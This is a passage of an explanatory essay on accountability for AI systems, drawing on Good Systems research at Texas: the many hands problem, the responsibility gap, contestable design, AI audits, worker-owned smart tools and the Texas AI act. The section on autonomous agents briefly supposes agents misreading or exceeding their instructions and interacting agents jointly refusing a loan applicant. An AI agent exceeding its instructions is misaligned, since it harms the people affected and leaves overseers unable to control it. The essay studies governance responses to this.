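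Thompson accepts legal and financial penalties for organisations, but he objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because its members are then all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Liability can also fall on individuals. A legal participant in the 2020 paper expected that patients injured in AI-assisted treatment would sue for malpractice, and that this would raise the question of whether the clinician was competent to rely on the AI. A clinician held liable in this way may have had no say in buying the system and no means of examining it.

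### AI agents that act on their own

The bank's scoring model performs one task in the same way until somebody changes it. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so the people who built it may not know in advance what it will do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) connects this with the "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias described in 2004. Manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but it is hard to hold them responsible when a machine behaves in ways they could neither foresee nor control. Matthias thought society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do.

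The responsibility gap comes from a lack of control and could arise with a single machine and a single maker, whereas the many hands problem comes from the number of contributors. Agents can combine the two because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out, several agents that interact to reach a joint result create a many hands problem of their own. Suppose the bank's agent collects the bakery owner's documents, the data supplier's agent answers its queries, and the vendor's agent turns the answers into a decision. The refusal might then come from a misunderstanding between the three agents that no engineer designed and no company saw when testing its own agent separately.

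Agents could make failures easier to trace, because companies can log every message their agents send, while no one can log every conversation in a government office. An investigator with access to all three companies' logs might find the source of the misunderstanding quickly. But finding the cause does not make anyone accountable for it. An agent can produce an explanation of what it did, and a forum can question it, but a fine or a dismissal has no effect on it. If accountability requires that the actor may face consequences, as Bovens holds, some person or company has to answer for the agent.

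If that company says nobody could have predicted what the agent did, Thompson's point about ignorance weakens the excuse. A manager can be at fault for failing to guard against a familiar kind of mistake without having foreseen the particular one, and companies that use agents in 2026 have every reason to expect that an agent will sometimes misread its instructions or exceed them. Although the bank could not have known that its agent would misunderstand this applicant's papers, it could have decided, before it let an agent refuse anyone a loan, which of its managers would have to explain the refusals and have the power to reverse them.

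## What the team recommends for design and governance

### Systems that people can challenge and adjust

*Many hands make many fingers to point* ties accountability to building systems that people can challenge, interrogate and, "most importantly", adjust in use when the results are counter-intuitive or the effects unpredictable. For example, a bank manager could have the power to reverse an AI agent's refusals. The paper proposes this approach as a remedy for the powerlessness of users who do not know a system well.

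In the case of the refused bakery loan, the applicant could challenge the refusal if she had somewhere to send an objection and a person there could change the result. To interrogate it, she or the loan officer would need to be able to find out that the gap in her earnings lowered her score, and whether she would have got the loan without it. Adjusting the system might mean letting the officer record why she stopped work. If the bank kept seeing similar cases, it could also have the vendor change how the model treats such gaps. Unlike a successful appeal, that change would also help applicants who never thought of complaining.

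It matters who counts as a user, because the loan officer operates the software while the applicant only receives its result. A vendor could give officers a button for overruling scores, truthfully advertise the product as adjustable, and leave the applicant as powerless as before. The button would also let human prejudice back into decisions, which the bank may have hoped to reduce by buying a model, so someone would need to check which applicants benefit when officers overrule scores.

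Contesting a decision also takes time and confidence, and it comes too late when the harm is irreversible. A bank can grant a loan after an appeal, but the families in Minab could not appeal against a target list. When a mistake can't be undone, someone other than the people affected has to question the system's output before anyone uses it.

### The whole infrastructure and the comparison with cars

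Slota and colleagues want ethics and regulation to cover the whole infrastructure around an algorithm and not only its design, because the people they interviewed attributed harm to many causes besides design. Infrastructure includes data sources, laws, organisations, habits and even terms of service. At the bank, a review of the whole infrastructure would cover the contract with the data supplier, the loan officer's screen and the complaints procedure as well as the model.

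A regulator who has to examine everything may not know where to start, and a duty that covers the whole infrastructure can easily end up assigned to no one in particular. The recommendation therefore needs something like Thompson's proposal to put named people in charge of finding and correcting weaknesses.

The team also wants better "socialization" of AI, so that the public understands the technology and the duties that go with it well enough to judge it. When a technology is well socialized, people know enough to notice when someone misrepresents it, and misunderstandings are easier to correct. In the 2020 paper, Slota and colleagues give the example of cars. Few drivers know how a factory builds a car, but they broadly know what drivers and manufacturers are responsible for. Standards are enforced, drivers have places to buy fuel and get repairs, and people mostly agree on what a person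 must know to drive safely. Slota and colleagues accept that some people think widespread driving is bad for society, but they argue that anyone who decides to drive or build a car can find out what duties come with it.

The comparison with cars is a good answer to the complaint that ordinary people will never understand a neural network, since they do not need to understand fuel injection either. But it also suggests that the process could be slow. The US Congress passed a national vehicle safety law only in 1966, 58 years after the Model T went on sale, and until then carmakers had found it convenient to blame crashes on bad drivers. A public can share a clear understanding of who is responsible and still be wrong. Cars also change more slowly than AI. Someone who learned to drive in 1990 can manage a car built in 2026, but someone who learned in 2020 what AI can do would now be badly out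 of date. The loan applicant is also more like a pedestrian than a driver, because she needs protection whether or not she understands the technology.

Training is one practical way to start. The City of Austin chose Sharon Strover, a media scholar in Good Systems, to lead a project on AI governance and training tools for city staff. Her team was surveying city employees and designing a curriculum, according to Good Systems' *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report*. The training would help employees who run AI systems, but residents affected by those systems would still need a way to learn what they can ask for.

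### Rewarding the work of ethics

Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023), in *Locating the work of artificial intelligence ethics*, found that personal values and professional commitments shape the work of AI ethics. They also describe this work as "situated meaning-making", which roughly means that people work out what matters as they handle particular data and algorithms. If that is right, a checklist cannot replace a conscientious engineer, and much of the ethics work may stop when that engineer changes jobs.

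The paper concludes that preventing AI from behaving unethically is not enough, and that ethics work needs incentives. An employer could schedule project time for it, count it towards promotion, and give someone the authority to delay a launch. The danger is that people produce whatever the company rewards, so a company that counts ethics reviews will get many, including some that are worthless.

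Rewards for individual engineers may also miss the people who matter most, their managers. Some of the professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) had identified bias but felt unable to act because they expected resistance or their leaders had dismissed such concerns before. Interviewees compared AI development to the "Wild West", where companies stand to gain much more than they risk. They thought fines worked to some extent, and some suggested that barring an offending company from certain activities would work better because it would hurt profits more.

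Fleischmann's own argument to companies is about reputation. He told Good Systems that organisations build trust slowly and at great expense and can lose it "in an instant", so they should consider in advance what could go wrong. This is persuasive for a company whose failures make the news, but it gives a bank much less reason to worry about a polite, unfair refusal if the applicant never learns it was unfair.

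Fleischmann says that job titles like "AI ethics specialist" did not exist in 2016, and that many companies have set up ethics boards since then but a lot of them have also disbanded those boards. A company can withdraw any reward it created voluntarily, which is a reason to want some of the pressure to come from customers, professional bodies or the law.

### Comparing the new with what it replaces

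The remaining recommendation, from the 2021 paper *Something New Versus Tried and True*, is not to assume that innovative AI is good AI. One reason is the rush to market described in the 2020 paper. Before replacing an existing procedure, a buyer could run the new system alongside it on the same cases. The comparison should include things the old procedure did that no one wrote down, such as letting a loan officer listen to an applicant's explanation.

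This does not always favour the old procedure, because keeping a bad one while waiting for perfect evidence about a new one also harms people. A short trial may miss effects that appear only at scale.

The 2021 paper also covers how regulation restricts or supports innovation. The discussion of standards by Slota and colleagues suggests how rules can help. Engineers hold licences and work to approved design codes, which give their peers a way to judge the work and reduce the professional risk of doing it. Standards for fairness could similarly let designers build fairness into a product without worrying that they won't be able to defend the result. But people have to interpret such standards, and two engineers will agree on the length of a metre much sooner than on whether a lending model is fair. Whoever writes the standard also puts their own values into it.

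### Whether outside audits build trust

Somebody also has to check whether companies meet the standards. Fleischmann and Tina Lassiter, a former IT lawyer who was then his doctoral student, studied how AI auditing professionals see the relationship between audits and trust in AI. The title of their 2024 paper contrasts two views of an audit, "Something Fast and Cheap" and "A Core Element of Building Trust". The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, in which the AI maker IBM is a partner, funded the research, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Tina Lassiter, PhD*. In May 2026, Lassiter completed a dissertation on algorithmic auditing in Canada, Germany, Singapore and the United States.

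Other research with auditors suggests that fast, cheap audits are a serious risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) reports no consensus on what makes an auditor independent, and says that auditors struggle to get the data they need. It adds that companies have long used audits for regulatory arbitrage, satisfying the letter of a rule while avoiding its purpose. A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* said that without a clear idea of what an audit is, lawmakers may pass laws that only appear to achieve their goals.

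Audits of hiring software can be narrow. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 17 practitioners and experts about bias audits that compare hiring rates across races and genders. Suppose a tool passes 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women. The women's rate is then 80% of the men's. That figure is useful, but an auditor cannot tell from it why the tool rejected a particular woman or whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job.

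Ojewale et al. (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations and examined 435 auditing tools. They found many tools for evaluating AI systems and managing standards, but these often failed to help auditors achieve accountability in practice. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* similarly found that audits concentrate on bias, privacy and explainability and neglect approaches that look at people and organisations as well as software. The Texas team criticised ethical standards for the same narrowness. The auditors also had too few staff and little usable guidance. Even so, the study describes their role as critical because they are building frameworks and interpreting vague regulations.

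Proposals from 2025 would make auditing more like an established profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) discusses training, certification and codes of conduct, with medicine and law as precedents, and the Partnership on AI wants policymakers to prioritize a skills framework and professional standards. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) go further, arguing for audits that the government requires and oversees. These audits would cover the data, the model and its deployment, which is closer to the infrastructural view than testing the algorithm alone. Farley and Lansang also expect audits to speed up the technology's progress as the public learns to value them, though that depends on the audits deserving the public's trust.

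The largest American developers are about to try outside auditing without most of this in place. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. On Bovens's definition, an audit adds to accountability only if the findings reach somebody who can question the company and ensure that it faces consequences. If an auditor reports only to the managers who hired her, they can ignore her findings even if her work is thorough and useful.

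### Smart hand tools

Fleischmann's hand-tool project, with its switch to an attachment that workers can own, puts several of these recommendations to work.

The team began by interviewing supervisors of skilled trade workers in a city government. *AI as an Emancipatory Technology*, a January 2024 conference paper based on those interviews, suggested combining smart tools with data cooperatives, in which workers would pool their data and decide together how to use it. Later that year, *Works for Me* (Collier, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2024) explored designing tools with workers to personalise their training.

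For the 2025 paper *Workers Who Care*, the researchers held interviews, focus groups and design workshops with City of Austin workers and supervisors. According to Good Systems' summary, everyday care, such as mentoring a colleague, maintaining tools properly and communicating clearly, was essential to safety and efficiency. The tools that the researchers and participants designed together therefore include safety alerts, training simulations and feedback during the job. The union apprentices in another 2025 paper, *"AI Is Not Gonna Take Our Jobs"*, thought smart tools could improve safety and were not worried about being replaced, but they were wary of surveillance.

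*Data sensors for safety, but not surveillance*, by Fleischmann, Greenberg and colleagues, gives the most detailed figures, drawn from a survey of 36 unionised workers conducted along with 18 interviews. At least 26 of the 36 strongly agreed with each of two statements: that workers should have a say in how technology is used in their work, and that they should control who sees data about that work. Nobody disagreed with either. No more than 14 were comfortable sharing even anonymous tool data with any one of the four groups listed: top management, supervisors, co-workers and union representatives. At least nine said they would not use the tool.

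The interviews help explain this caution. One worker thought data from many people would help "train people the right way". Another called it "playing a dangerous game", because the comparison could lead to confrontation if one site's figures were three times another's. Removing names would not solve that problem, since everyone would know which site had the worse figures.

The engineers have built a prototype sensor that fits drills, saws and other rotary tools. It can identify the tool and recognise specific tasks. The team also developed four machine-learning methods for assessing a user's skill. All four could tell novices from experts, although experts were harder to rank because their performance varied less. These assessments are useful for training, but they would also be very useful to an employer deciding whom to dismiss. A worker who owns the attachment has a reason to refuse a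 request for the data, but this may not protect the worker much if sharing the data becomes a condition of getting the job. Workers would probably need a union agreement or a law to support their refusal.

Fleischmann told Good Systems that he now imagines an interface that would let workers design new software features without writing code. That would be a fairly literal version of a system that people can adjust as they use it. The team still has to show that it works, because giving workers the attachment for feedback is a later stage of the project.

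### Austin and the Texas act

Several Good Systems researchers sat on the City of Austin's AI Advisory Council, and several testified at hearings on the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which the governor signed in 2025. Fleischmann told Good Systems that he was proud of the common ground he had found with Republicans and Democrats on regulating AI responsibly. He remains "cautiously optimistic" that AI will generally be a force for good, although he thinks the stakes are far greater than when the programme began.

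The act took effect on 1 January 2026. It is narrower than the bill lawmakers first considered, which would have made companies assess the effects of "high-risk" systems. The act prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. State agencies and health care providers who use AI in treatment must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

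Parts of the act fit the team's recommendations, though this doesn't mean the papers influenced it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing or substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework, so careful companies get some legal protection. The act also creates a "sandbox", in which companies can test new systems for up to 36 months with some rules relaxed. The sandbox is an attempt to make regulation support innovation, but whether it leads to better systems will depend on what the state asks participants to measure.

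The act's emphasis on intent fits the team's findings poorly. People in the 26 interviews described harm from incomplete data, commercial haste and decisions spread over many organisations, and hardly ever from anyone wanting to hurt people. Under the act, evidence that a system treats one group worse does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. If the bakery owner lived in Texas, she could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under the act. The act also would not require the bank to tell her that a model had scored her application or to let anyone reconsider it.
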